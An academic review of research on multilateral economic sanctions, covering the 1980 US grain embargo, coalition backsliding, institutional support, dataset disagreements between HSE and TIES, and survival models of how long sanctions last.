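Drezner's main example of backsliding is the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union. President Carter announced it on 4 January 1980, eight days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The United States had agreed to sell the Soviet Union up to 25 million tons of wheat and corn that year, but the embargo blocked 17 million tons, leaving only the 8 million promised under a five-year agreement (Cochrane 1980, *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*).

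Officials from Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community met in Washington on 12 January to discuss whether to replace the missing grain. Drezner reports that Argentina pledged restraint and then changed its mind within days. In Cochrane's chronology, published the same year, Argentina dissented at the meeting itself. If Cochrane is right, Argentina never joined the coalition, and the coalition lost no members in January. Drezner and Cochrane agree that Argentina later signed a five-year deal to supply the Soviet Union.

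American records show that the other exporters' decisions depended on one another. In May the United States asked them to ship less grain to the Soviet Union than they had that year, and they refused. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that Australia and the Community would at least not increase their sales if the other exporters made similar commitments. Canada seemed unwilling to accept any limit. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* records an agriculture official's view that Australia would follow if Canada cooperated.

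Carter telephoned the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, on 10 June. Trudeau agreed to keep shipments at the 1979–80 level until December, but would make no commitment beyond that. By July, Canada, Australia and the Community had all made new sales for the coming crop year. President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981.

Carter told Trudeau that the others would follow Canada. He might have said this only to persuade Trudeau, but his officials had told each other the same thing in secret, so they probably believed it. This makes the embargo a well-documented case of conditional cooperation.

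The records give less support to the idea that Argentina started the collapse. Drezner quotes the political scientist Robert Paarlberg, who thought Argentina's profits inspired the other exporters to reconsider. However, Brzezinski reported that Canadian officials opposed the embargo because they considered it ineffective and burdensome. He expected Trudeau to say that restraint would be pointless if the Soviet harvest was average. Argentina's sales may have made the embargo less effective, but Canada would have faced the burden and the uncertain Soviet harvest even without those sales.

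Cochrane's figures, in millions of tons, show how far other suppliers made up for the lost American grain between January and June 1980:

| Soviet grain imports | Expected without the embargo | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| From other countries | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Total | 20.6 | 14.6 |

Other countries replaced about half of what the United States withheld. The Soviet Union paid more for the grain and its transport, and deliveries from many small suppliers clogged its ports. Drezner notes that it still imported a record 31 million tons in 1980, which matches Cochrane's total for the twelve months to June 1980. More than half of that total arrived before the embargo began, and Cochrane estimated that imports would have reached 37.5 million tons without the embargo. The embargo therefore put modest pressure on the Soviet Union, and that pressure might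 have grown because the Soviet harvest of 1980 was also poor.

Members could weaken the embargo without formally leaving it. The European Community stopped subsidising grain exports to the Soviet Union from 16 January, but exporters could still use licences issued earlier. The Community exported 516,000 tonnes of wheat to the Soviet Union between August 1979 and April 1980, compared with 5,000 tonnes in the whole of the previous marketing year (Hansard, 1980). The figures do not show how much of this wheat left after the embargo began.

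Argentina gained far more. According to Papers Past's *Reagan’s grain decision still mystifies*, the Soviet Union paid a premium for Argentine grain and bought about nine million tonnes in the 1980–81 crop year. Yet Hufbauer and colleagues gave the embargo a fairly high cooperation score, which does not show how much of that cooperation ended.

### How one departure can empty a coalition

A hypothetical coalition shows why some departures do little damage and others cause a collapse. Ten states have imposed sanctions together. One will keep them even alone, another will keep them as long as at least one other state does, a third needs two others, and so on up to the most reluctant, which needs all nine. At first every state stays, because each has nine partners.

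If the most reluctant state leaves, each of the nine remaining states still has eight partners. None of them needs more than eight to stay, so no others leave.

If the most committed state leaves instead, the other nine again have eight partners each. The state that needs nine is now one short, so it leaves too. The remaining eight states have seven partners each, so the one that needs eight leaves. This continues until no states are left.

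Now suppose that an institution makes every state content with two fewer partners than before. (The three most committed states will then stay even if they are alone.) The most reluctant state now needs seven partners, so the coalition survives the loss of any single member:

| First state to leave | Members left, original needs | Members left, needs lowered by two |
|---|---|---|
| The one that needed nine partners | 9 | 9 |
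| The one that needed five | 5 | 9 |
| The one that needed none | 0 | 9 |

The stronger coalition would also survive the loss of any two members, but not the loss of its three most committed ones. Without those three, the other seven states have only six partners each. The state that now needs seven therefore leaves, and the rest follow as before. In this example, an institution helps the coalition survive some losses, but a large enough shock can still destroy it.

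All ten states apply the sanctions at first under both sets of needs, so a score for initial cooperation would be the same for both. Drezner similarly describes an imposing coalition built on "wafer-thin" support. Martin expects contagion to help build a coalition, but it can also break one up.

The example also casts doubt on the usual account of the grain embargo. Drezner describes Argentina as the most reluctant exporter, and in the example the most reluctant state's departure is harmless. In a real coalition it could be dangerous if that state supplied enough of the product to make the others' restraint pointless, as a large grain exporter might. But by June 1980 American officials had already given up on Argentina and thought Canada's decision would determine Australia's. In Drezner's account, however, Australia raised its sales before Canada did, which fits the officials' view less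 well.

### The test on 110 episodes

If backsliding is why coalitions fail, coalitions with institutional support should do better than ad hoc ones. Drezner tested this on 110 episodes from the second edition of the HSE study. He counted an episode as supported if an international organisation mandated or officially condoned the sanctions. His measure of concessions runs from 0 for none to 4 for complete acceptance of a major demand, so halting an invasion counts for more than apologising for an insult.

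Each step up the four-point cooperation scale lowers the predicted concession by 0.594. Institutional support lowers it by 1.396, although this figure is not statistically significant. The interaction between support and cooperation adds 0.915 for each point on the cooperation scale.

The interaction looks like strong evidence for institutions, but it makes sense only in combination with the other two terms. For a supported coalition at the top of the scale, the sum is −1.396 + 4 × (−0.594 + 0.915), or about −0.11. The combinations work out as follows:

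| Cooperation | Without institutional support | With institutional support |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | −0.59 | −1.08 |
| Minor (2) | −1.19 | −0.75 |
| Modest (3) | −1.78 | −0.43 |
| Significant (4) | −2.38 | −0.11 |

These values are positions on the model's underlying scale, not points of concession, and only the differences between them matter. With everything else held equal, an ad hoc coalition with significant cooperation scores 1.78 lower than a state acting alone without support, while a supported coalition scores 0.48 higher. When Drezner used the HSE measure of success instead of the size of the concession, ad hoc coalitions' disadvantage was almost as large, at 1.67, but supported coalitions' advantage fell to 0.17.

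Drezner's evidence that ad hoc cooperation makes sanctions less effective is therefore much clearer than his evidence that supported cooperation works better than acting alone. He concludes that supported sanctions are significantly more effective than unilateral ones, but the published coefficients do not establish this. The interaction term measures how support changes the effect of adding partners, not whether supported sanctions outperform unilateral ones. Testing whether the gain of 0.48 is significant would also require the covariances between the three estimates, which the article does not report.

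The small number of cases is another reason for caution. Only 24 episodes had institutional support and only ten had significant cooperation, so both figures in the last row depend on the same ten cases. Both also depend on the assumption that every step on the cooperation scale has the same effect.

Drezner infers backsliding from the poor results of coalitions that began with broad cooperation but no institutional support, since no variable in the regression records whether any state left. The same pattern could arise without backsliding. As with Martin's results, institutions may simply endorse sanctions that governments already support. Ad hoc coalitions may also form in disputes that an institution declined to take up because its members disagreed.

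A record of departures would help but would not settle the matter, because the theory also depends on what the target expects. If the target government thinks an ad hoc coalition will fall apart, it may refuse to concede, and the coalition would then fail even though every member would have stayed.

### Payments, reassurance and political cover

Drezner suggests that institutions can keep a coalition together by paying wavering members, reassuring them about each other, and protecting them from pressure at home.

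Payments compensate the members that lose most. Jordan, Turkey and other states near Iraq received them after joining the 1990 sanctions. In the invented coalition, a state that has been paid can be willing to stay with fewer partners. Drezner prefers payments to threats of punishment, which would be costly to carry out once a member had left.

Reassurance changes what members believe about each other. Suppose a false report says that two of the ten states have dropped their sanctions. Every state then thinks it has seven partners, so the state that needs eight and the state that needs nine actually leave. An institution that meets regularly and circulates reliable information could prevent this without paying anyone. The exporters discussing the grain embargo also met, but no organisation bound them to limit their sales, and reliable news would only have confirmed that Canada was wavering.

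Political cover helps a government that wants to stay in a coalition but faces opposition at home. In the dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1993 and 1994, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without UN backing, partly because Japanese political parties had potentially embarrassing financial links with Chosensoren, an association of Korean residents in Japan. Drezner quotes Jennifer Lind's argument that confronting this group would do a Japanese government far less political damage at home than affronting the UN would. The Clinton administration halted its push for sanctions, so nobody found out whether UN backing would have kept Japan in the coalition.

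Institutional support also deters governments from leaving a coalition, but only if they value the institution. Abandoning an ad hoc coalition damages only that coalition, whereas defying an institution also weakens an organisation the state may need for other purposes.

In Drezner's theory, institutional support should also persuade the target that waiting is useless. His evidence is NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, when the alliance held together for about three months despite domestic pressure on Greece and Italy. A senior Yugoslav official later said that the leadership had expected the alliance to split weeks earlier. This is good evidence that targets wait for coalitions to break up. But Belgrade waited even though an institution backed the campaign, so that support did not persuade it that waiting was useless, at least not quickly.

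### Small institutions and large ones

Drezner's regression treats all institutional support as equal. Bryan Early and Robert Spice argued that small organisations should control their members better than large ones. Early writes in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (Cato Unbound) that a large organisation lacks the resources to monitor every member or to pay all the members that could profit from trading with the target. Members of a small organisation are also more likely to agree that the target deserves sanctions.

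Early and Spice examined 164 sanctions episodes between 1950 and 2002 to see which outside states undermined the sanctions by trading with the target. For five organisations, they compared how members behaved when the organisation had obliged them to impose sanctions and when it had not. They classed the European Union and the Arab League as small, and the UN, the Organization of American States and the pan-African organisation as large.

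The two small organisations were very effective at stopping members from undermining their sanctions. This is especially striking for the European Union, whose members were otherwise more likely than other states to undermine sanctions by trading with the target. Several had done so with Iran before the EU joined the American sanctions. None of the large organisations, including the UN, seemed to restrain its members.

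Size may not be the reason. Only two of the five organisations count as small, and they differ from the rest in other ways. The European Union, for example, can pass trade rules that take effect in every member at once, as the Falklands ban showed. Five organisations are too few to separate the effect of size from that of legal powers or shared interests.

The result for the UN could also partly reflect which disputes reach it. If the UN receives the cases with the most determined smugglers, as *Sanctions-Busting, Material Power, and Institutional Support for Economic Sanctions* suggests, its sanctions could reduce illegal trade and still look ineffective compared with sanctions in easier cases. Early's remark that states routinely violated UN sanctions on Iraq and Libya fits both explanations.

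The findings conflict less with Drezner's than they seem to, because Drezner was mainly concerned with governments that openly change their policy, whereas Early and Spice measured trade. A UN mandate might persuade a government to keep its sanctions law in place while its companies keep selling to the target. Support from a large institution would then do more to preserve the formal coalition than to maintain economic pressure on the target.

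### Governments that do not police their own firms

A government may also prefer its own firms to break its sanctions. Bapat and Kwon (2015), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, model a sender that has passed a sanctions law and must decide whether to enforce it. Enforcement may cause its firms to lose market share in the target country to foreign competitors, so many senders have reason to enforce their own laws weakly.

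The model implies that sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firm has a moderate share of the target's market. A simplified calculation, not taken from the model, shows why this could be so. Suppose the harm to the target is proportional to the firm's market share, and the chance that the government enforces the sanctions falls from 100 percent by one percentage point for each point of market share, because a larger share means more to lose. With a 10 percent share, enforcement is 90 percent likely, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent of the market. The expected harm is the same with a 90 percent share, because enforcement is only 10 percent likely. With a 50 percent share, it is 25 percent.

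This complicates the usual advice to recruit the target's largest trading partners. These partners can harm the target most if they enforce the sanctions, but their firms also have the most to lose. Bapat and Kwon add that senders are likely to impose sanctions only when the conditions do not favour success. They tested the implications of their model with the TIES data.

During its grain embargo against the Soviet Union, the United States stopped restraining its own companies' sales of foreign grain. Cochrane's chronology records that on 18 June 1980 private companies learned that the informal controls on these sales were no longer in effect. Eight days earlier, Carter had asked Trudeau to hold back Canadian grain. American firms could now sell the Soviet Union other countries' grain while American farmers' exports remained restricted.

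A study of coalitions could easily miss a change like this, because the American embargo stayed in force for another ten months and the United States remained the coalition's leading member. Weak enforcement by one member might also lead others to relax theirs, since governments that see the primary sender's firms trading with the target have less reason to restrain their own firms. Bapat and Kwon's model covers the relationship between a government and its firms, so this extension to a coalition remains untested.

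### Institutions and the risk of retaliation

Members may also leave a coalition because the target retaliates. Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* examines when targets impose countersanctions, meaning sanctions on the states that sanctioned them. About a fifth of the sanctions in the TIES dataset came from senders whose combined economies were smaller than the target's, and these senders have the most to fear from retaliation.

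Mertens argues that institutional support protects senders in two ways. It warns the target that other members of the organisation may join in if the dispute escalates, and it makes the original sanctions look legitimate, so that retaliation seems less justified. The statistical model predicts these chances of countersanctions within a year:

| | Sender's economy over 100 times the target's | Sender's economy under a third of the target's |
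|---|---|---|
| Without institutional support | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| With institutional support | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Support makes almost no difference to a very powerful sender, which the target would rarely dare to sanction anyway, but it removes most of the risk of retaliation for a weak one. This could matter a good deal to a coalition's smaller members. However, Mertens measured a sender's strength by the coalition's combined size in the main analysis and did not test whether protected members stayed longer.

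The estimates depend on only 73 cases of countersanctions. TIES does not record whether a sanction was meant as retaliation, so Mertens counted any sanctions that the target imposed on the sender within 365 days. Institutions might also choose to support sanctions that are unlikely to provoke a response, but a model that allows for this gave similar results. When Mertens compared the same pairs of states over eleven years, institutional support still reduced the risk of countersanctions for weak senders, but its separate effect was no longer statistically significant.

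The historical examples are less persuasive than the statistics. In 1973 Arab oil producers coordinated an embargo through their own organisation and cut output by at least 5 percent a month to put pressure on the United States and other supporters of Israel. The organisation reduced each member's incentive to sell more while the others cut back. The United States did not retaliate with countersanctions, but its need for the oil and its inability to raise its own production quickly might be enough to explain that.

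Mertens tested fourteen institutions separately and found a significant reduction in retaliation for eleven of them, including the World Trade Organization and the Organization for African Unity, which both have many members. Early and Spice had found that the Organization for African Unity did not stop its own members from undermining sanctions. A large institution may therefore discourage a target from retaliating even when it has little control over what its members' firms sell.

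## Whether more senders and more demands help or hurt

Governments can also leave a coalition because the target offers them something they want. In 2002 Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan used spatial theory to explain when this is likely. The theory represents the outcome each government wants as a point on a line or plane. As Walentek summarises their argument, several senders should do better than one if they make a single demand. If they make several demands, they should do better only if an international organisation enforces the sanctions. Without one, extra senders may make the sanctions less effective.

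### An offer that splits three senders

In an invented example, three senders want a target to cut its missile programme by 4, 6 and 8 units respectively, and the target wants no cuts. If they jointly demand 4 units, the target cannot win any of them over by offering less, because all three prefer 4 to any smaller cut. If they demand 6, only the sender that wanted 4 would prefer an offer of 5.

Now add a second issue, self-rule for a breakaway province. Some senders may want the target to grant little self-rule because they have restless provinces of their own. Sender A wants 9 units of missile cuts and no self-rule, written as (9, 0). B wants (8, 2) and C wants (1, 10). They jointly demand the average, (6, 4). The target offers (6, 1), which meets the missile demand in full but grants only a quarter of the self-rule. Each government's dissatisfaction is the straight-line distance between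 what it wants and what it gets:

| | Wants | Distance from the demand (6, 4) | Distance from the offer (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | (9, 0) | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Sender B | (8, 2) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Sender C | (1, 10) | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Target | (0, 0) | 7.2 | 6.1 |

A and B both prefer the offer to their coalition's demand. If they accept the offer, C must sanction the target alone or give up.

A different joint demand would not have made the coalition safe. The target and a sender can both gain from changing the demand unless it lies on the straight line between their preferred outcomes. The lines from the target to A, B and C meet only at (0, 0), where the target concedes nothing, so a demand for any concession lies on at most one of them. The target can therefore tempt at least two of the senders, although it may need a different offer for each.

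The deal with A and B might not last either. C could propose (7, 3), which C and B both prefer to (6, 1). Walentek's summary refers here to the chaos theorem, which implies that when a group decides several issues by majority, some majority will usually prefer an alternative to the current proposal.

An organisation can prevent the split by controlling the agenda. If its members may vote only on whether the target has met the joint demand in full, the offer of (6, 1) never comes to a vote. A and B could still lift their sanctions, but only by defying the organisation. A would gain 1.8 units from the offer and B would gain 0.6, so both keep their sanctions if each would lose more than its gain by defying the organisation.

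The fixed agenda can prevent a settlement. If the target loses 8 units under the sanctions, it will accept the joint demand, under which it loses 7.2. If it loses only 6.5 under the sanctions, it will refuse the joint demand, although it would have accepted (6, 1). In that case the organisation has kept the coalition together by blocking a settlement that two of its three members preferred, and the sanctions continue.

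Research on the UN gives some support for making few demands. Sanctions & Security's *Key Research Findings*, which summarises work from 1992 to 2008, lists a clear and very limited number of demands among the conditions for success. But fewer demands are also easier for the target to meet, so they might help a single sender as much as a coalition.

### More damage, less political effect

The economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg gave a different reason why large coalitions may be less effective than expected. They drew on public choice theory, which treats a government's policy as the result of pressure from competing interest groups. On this view, sanctions work by weakening the groups that support the policy or strengthening those that oppose it, so who bears the damage matters more than the total damage.

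Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, accept that a coalition worsens the target's terms of trade more than a single sender can. The target pays more for its imports and gets less for its exports. But this also increases the profits, which they call sanctions rents, of anyone who can still trade across the border.

Widening the coalition changes who collects those rents. In *Alternatives to Comprehensive Sanctions*, Kaempfer and Lowenberg (2000) contrast the American grain embargo, which let farmers in other countries sell legally at higher prices, with a hypothetical ban by nearly every country on selling computers to Iraq. Computers could then reach Iraq only by smuggling, and Iraqi merchants would probably do much of it. The target's leaders are well placed to take a share of the profits. Kaempfer and Lowenberg cite Rhodesia, Haiti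 and Serbia as places where sanctions may have enriched the people they were meant to remove.

Suppose a country imports 100 units of a good at a price of 10. One sender's ban raises the price to 11 and cuts imports to 95 units, so foreign traders share an extra 95 from the higher price. A near-universal ban raises the price to 20 and cuts imports to 30 units, so smugglers collect an extra 300, before their costs. The country is much worse off, but a regime that controls the smuggling may be richer, and the opposition may have less money for its campaigns.

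A single sender can sometimes choose its sanctions more precisely. White South Africans spent three times as large a share of their income on cigarettes as black South Africans, so Kaempfer and Lowenberg suggest that banning tobacco exports to the country would have hurt the supporters of apartheid most. The senders' actual choices had more to do with their own economies. The United States banned imports that competed with American steel, textiles and farm products, while European governments exempted the coal they needed. Each new coalition member adds more interests of this kind.

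The argument does not establish which effect is larger. Kaempfer and Lowenberg also think sanctions can encourage a target's opposition by showing it has outside support, and a broad coalition should encourage it more than a single state would. Their claim about the statistics of the time was better supported. Senator Richard Lugar had said that almost all the academic work showed sanctions had to be multilateral. They replied that the literature suggested "nothing of the kind", because studies of the HSE data had found no significant link between cooperation and success.

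### Why TIES gave the opposite answer

That changed when Bapat and Morgan (2009) repeated the comparison with the first version of TIES, which covered 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. According to Walentek, the advantage was clearest in security disputes, and multilateral sanctions also do better in the enlarged TIES.

Bapat and Morgan tested three explanations for the earlier HSE result and found support only for the spatial one. As Miers and Morgan had predicted, multilateral sanctions were most effective when they concerned a single issue, or when they concerned several issues and an international organisation coordinated the sanctions. Walentek warns, however, that few multilateral cases involved several issues, so a handful of coding errors could have produced the result.

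Part of the reversal may come from differences in what the datasets count as multilateral. HSE scores how much cooperation the primary sender received. In TIES, Morgan and colleagues treat several senders as one case if the senders coordinated their efforts or made identical demands, and they treat the European Union as a single sender when it adopts a common policy. A ban by every EU government can therefore appear in TIES as the work of one sender.

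Threats offer another possible explanation, since HSE contains very few that succeeded without sanctions. The following invented figures show how leaving them out could reverse the comparison:

| | Coalitions | Single senders |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 40 | 100 |
| Target gives in to the threat | 20 | 20 |
| Senders impose sanctions | 20 | 80 |
| Imposed sanctions that succeed | 5 | 28 |
| Success rate, imposed sanctions only | 25% | 35% |
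| Success rate, all attempts | 63% | 48% |

Coalitions do worse here once sanctions begin, but only because their threats have already won over the more willing targets.

This explanation depends on coalitions making effective threats, but *How Many Hands to Make Sanctions Work?* (Weber and Schneider 2020) found that American threats succeeded more often than the EU's. The EU was also less likely to impose sanctions, and imposed milder ones, when its economic links with the target were more varied. A target that knows this has reason to doubt an EU threat. The EU is only one coalition, and an unusual one, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole reversal to threats.

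The larger number of minor disputes in TIES may also help explain the reversal, but the reason remains uncertain. The newer result deserves more weight because it draws on many more cases.

### Testing every combination of variables

Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same data by controlling for different variables. To address this, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, took eighteen variables from earlier studies and ran a regression with every possible combination of them, for a total of 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, models. Each variable appeared in 131,072 of them. An episode counted as a success if the target gave in partly or fully, or if the two sides negotiated a settlement.

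They called a relationship robust if it stayed statistically significant at the 10 percent level whatever other variables the model included, and weakly robust if it nearly always had the same sign but was significant in only about half of the models. The cost of sanctions to the sender met neither standard, because its estimated effect was positive in about half of the models and negative in the rest.

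Bapat and colleagues found two robust predictors of success: the involvement of an international institution and severe or major costs to the target. Both held among all 842 cases analysed, among the 664 with threats and among the 510 with imposed sanctions. They report that their main findings also held when they no longer counted negotiated settlements as successes.

Having more than one sender had no systematic effect in any of the three analyses. A quarter of the models containing the variable for multiple senders, 32,768 of them, included neither target costs nor institutions, so neither control could mask an effect. If partners had a large effect by raising the target's costs or through institutions, it should have been visible in those models. This is an inference from the study's design, because Bapat and colleagues pooled the results of all the models.

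Alliances and rivalries, the two variables closest to Drezner's idea of conflict expectations, had no systematic effect on success either.

The spatial argument is about the combination of several senders, several issues and no institution. The 2013 study estimated only the separate effect of each variable, so it did not test this argument. Bapat and colleagues acknowledge they left such combinations for future work.

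Running more models also cannot correct a problem they all share. If coders rated the costs as severe partly because they knew the target had given in, every regression would contain the same error. None of the eighteen variables records whether the sender also used military force, which Kaempfer and Lowenberg note was common in the costliest episodes. Institutions may still be choosing to back sanctions that were likely to succeed anyway.

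### Threats and imposed sanctions

Several variables mattered only at one stage, and two changed direction between them:

| | Success of threats | Success of imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| International institution involved | Higher, robust | Higher, robust |
| Severe or major costs to the target | Higher, robust | Higher, robust |
| More than one issue | Lower, weakly robust | Higher, weakly robust |
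| Aid cuts or asset freezes | Lower, weakly robust | Higher, weakly robust |
| Target depends on trade with the sender | Unclear | Higher, weakly robust |
| Sender also offers aid or other rewards | Higher, weakly robust | Unclear |
| United States is the primary sender | Higher, weakly robust | Unclear |
| More than one sender | Unclear | Unclear |

Bapat and colleagues suggest that selection explains some of these differences. If the sender has offered a reward and still has to impose sanctions, the target has probably decided the reward isn't worth the concession. Rewards can therefore help overall but appear to have no effect in a study of imposed sanctions.

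The result for several issues may have a simpler cause. A long list of demands is harder to satisfy, which could make a threat less likely to work. Once sanctions are in force, a long list also gives the target more ways to make a partial concession, which TIES users can count as a success. The stricter measure of success does not remove this problem because it still counts partial concessions.

The importance of the issue also had a robust effect on whether threats worked, but the direction of the effect is unclear. Bapat and colleagues write that threats worked better over salient issues such as territory and weapons. They also conclude that, across all cases, senders did better when the issue was less salient. Morgan and Kobayashi's later finding on threats is closer to this second conclusion.

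### What is settled about coalition size

Researchers broadly agree that a larger coalition can do more economic damage, and good evidence links severe damage and institutional involvement to success. The number of senders does not consistently predict success, and the claim that several demands weaken an ad hoc coalition is based on few cases. Peez's description of multilateral cooperation as "a key determinant" of success is reasonable for institutions and combined economic weight, but too strong for the number of governments alone.

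Counting governments can also overstate how much they cooperate. CSIS's *The Coordination Gap*, a think-tank study of sanctions by the G7 group of large democracies, points out that allies may all have "sanctioned Russia" while listing different people and firms. A company blocked by one government may be free to trade under another's rules, which makes those sanctions unilateral in practice. Even when allies sanctioned the same targets, they most often did so at different times. How much the members' lists overlap, and when, would be a better measure of the pressure on a target than the number of governments that announced sanctions.

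## How long sanctions last and what ends them

Most studies of coalition size compare successful and failed sanctions, with little analysis of how long each one lasted. A smaller group examines when sanctions end. The raw durations are similar in two quite different datasets. In the HSE episodes that Drezner analysed in 2000, sanctions lasted about five years on average, and 70 percent lasted less than five. Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023), in *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, found an average of 4.75 years among 539 sanctions from the GSDB, of which 70 percent lasted less than six.

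Both averages are probably too low because some of the sanctions had not ended. Drezner measured the length of ongoing sanctions only up to 1995, and 177 of the 539 later sanctions were still in force when the data stopped in 2018. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can account for such unfinished cases.

### Hazards in ten invented episodes

Suppose a researcher has data on ten sanctions episodes. Four ended in their first year, three when the target complied and one when the sender capitulated. Another ended in its second year when the target complied. Two more ended when the sender capitulated, one in its third year and one in its fifth. The other three were still running when the data stopped, after one, three and six years.

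| Year | Running at the start | Ended in compliance | Ended in capitulation | Hazard | Share lasting beyond this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 48% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 36% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 18% |

The hazard is the number of episodes that ended in a year divided by the number running when the year began. The last column is the survivor function, the share of episodes that last beyond a given time. It is the product of the yearly chances of not ending, so the share lasting beyond three years is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 36 percent.

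An unfinished episode stays in the table only for as long as the researcher observed it. Four of the ten episodes ended in the first year and one unfinished episode left the table, so five start the second year. Dropping all the unfinished episodes would leave seven, of which one lasted beyond three years, or 14 percent. Treating them as if they ended when the data stopped would give two out of ten, or 20 percent. Both shortcuts make sanctions look much shorter than they are.

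The method assumes that the reason a researcher stops observing an episode is unrelated to how that episode was going. Ending the data in a fixed year usually satisfies this assumption. Dropping a dispute because newspapers stopped covering it would violate it, since forgotten sanctions probably differ from prominent ones.

### The Weibull and Cox models

Yearly hazards fluctuate widely when samples are small (the 50 percent in the fifth year is based on two episodes), and the table cannot show whether rich targets hold out longer than poor ones. Statistical models can estimate such differences, but they require some assumptions.

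In a Weibull model, the hazard rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same as a sanction ages. It is proportional to t^(p − 1), where t is the sanction's age and p is a number estimated from the data. If p is 1, the hazard is constant. The hazard at four years is half what it was at one year if p is 0.5, and four times what it was if p is 2. The survivor function, which gives the share of sanctions that last beyond age t, is e^(−(t ÷ b)^p), where b sets the time scale and e is about 2.718. With p at 1 and b at five years, 37 percent of sanctions last beyond five years.

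A Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard, which can take any shape over time, by a factor that depends on each episode's characteristics. Suppose four episodes are running, one has a target in recession, and a recession doubles the hazard. When one episode ends, the chance that it is the one whose target is in recession is 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 40 percent. The researcher makes this calculation for every ending in the data and picks the factors that make the actual order of endings most likely.

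The basic Cox model assumes that each factor's effect on the hazard stays the same over time. A recession that doubles the hazard in the first month must also double it in the tenth year. Several of the findings below suggest that this assumption is often wrong for sanctions.

### Friends and rivals in Drezner's data

Drezner fitted a Weibull model to 112 episodes, partly because it can include those still running. The coefficients apply to the logarithm of a sanction's length, so exp(coefficient) is the factor by which a variable multiplies the expected length. The 95 percent ranges here follow from his t-statistics:

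| | Coefficient | Length multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior relations one step friendlier | −0.526 | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.82 |
| Target turns away from the sender, per step | 0.727 | 2.07 | 0.96 to 4.46 |
| Institutional support | 0.479 | 1.61 | 0.66 to 3.94 |
| International cooperation one step higher | 0.007 | 1.01 | 0.68 to 1.49 |

The regression codes prior relations as 1 (antagonistic), 2 (neutral) or 3 (cordial). Each step towards friendlier relations cuts the expected length of sanctions by about 41 percent, for example from five years to just under three. Two steps, from antagonistic to cordial, cut it by 65 percent. Prior relations are the only explanatory variable that is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the result fits Drezner's theory that adversaries settle into deadlock.

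Neither cooperation nor institutional support had a significant effect on how long sanctions last. The estimated effect of cooperation is almost exactly zero. Sanctions with institutional support are estimated to last 61 percent longer, but the range is so wide that the true effect could be anything from a one-third decrease to a fourfold increase. The regression therefore leaves open whether institutions make sanctions last longer.

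Drezner also reports a sigma of 1.015. In this form of the model, p is 1 ÷ sigma, or 0.985, so the estimated hazard is almost constant, only about 3 percent lower after ten years than after one. A ten-year-old embargo would therefore be about as likely to end in the coming year as a new one with the same characteristics. However, a Weibull model cannot detect a hazard that falls at first and rises later, so a sigma near 1 is weaker evidence of a constant hazard than it seems.

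### Commitments and changes at home

Sean Bolks and Dina Al-Sowayel published an early study of duration, *How Long Do Economic Sanctions Last?*, in 2000. Later researchers cite it for the claims that democratic or troubled targets are more susceptible to sanctions and that longer sanctions succeed less often. The second claim is partly circular, because senders lift coercive sanctions once they have worked.

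Dorussen and Mo (2001), in *Ending Economic Sanctions*, modeled how governments use two kinds of commitment to strengthen their bargaining position. A government can tie itself to domestic groups that have an interest in the disputed policy. If it has promised such a group that sanctions will stay until the target holds free elections, it would face audience costs for accepting anything less, so the target may offer more. Sanctions also create opportunities for side payments, from which a government can profit politically. Both kinds of commitment make the dispute harder to settle. Dorussen and Mo found clear evidence, in data on sanctions begun between 1914 and 1990, that such commitments affect how long sanctions last.

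In Martin's theory, audience costs help a primary sender win partners. Those same costs may later make it harder for the sender to compromise with the target.

In *Ending Economic Coercion*, Krustev and Morgan (2011) argued that bargaining matters most at the start of a sanctions episode, and that shifts in the groups that support a government matter more as it continues. They reasoned that bargaining cannot explain sanctions that last for decades, because two governments that are only haggling over terms have little reason to go on that long, while shifts in domestic support cannot explain why some sanctions end very quickly. Their tests on the TIES data supported both explanations.

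In Drezner's model, a deadlock over an indivisible demand can last indefinitely, which makes long episodes slightly easier to reconcile with bargaining than Krustev and Morgan suggest. But that deadlock is stable, so it can end only if something outside the model changes, and a new set of supporters behind one of the governments is an obvious candidate. Krustev and Morgan's argument also affects how to read averages from TIES. Most cases in the dataset are short, so an average will mostly describe early bargaining and may be a poor guide to an embargo in its second decade.

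### Cutting off aid

Jeong (2019), in *Do sanction types affect the duration of economic sanctions?*, found that aid cuts in the TIES data brought target compliance sooner than other sanctions did, but that this advantage diminished as the episode went on. Jeong argued that ending aid hurts elites and a government's crucial supporters more than other sanctions do. In a summary for Devpolicy, Jeong estimated that compliance was about four to five times as likely when the sender suspended aid. If other sanctions had a 5 percent chance of bringing compliance in some period, an aid cut would have a 20 to 25 percent chance.

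Donors can suspend aid only to countries that receive it, and these tend to be poor, so poverty could explain part of the difference. Portela (2026) provides some evidence against this in a study of autocracies that treats aid suspensions as a separate category. Wealth helped targets resist economic sanctions but not aid suspensions. Portela's explanation is that targets can replace banned trade by trading with other countries, whereas substitute donors are rare.

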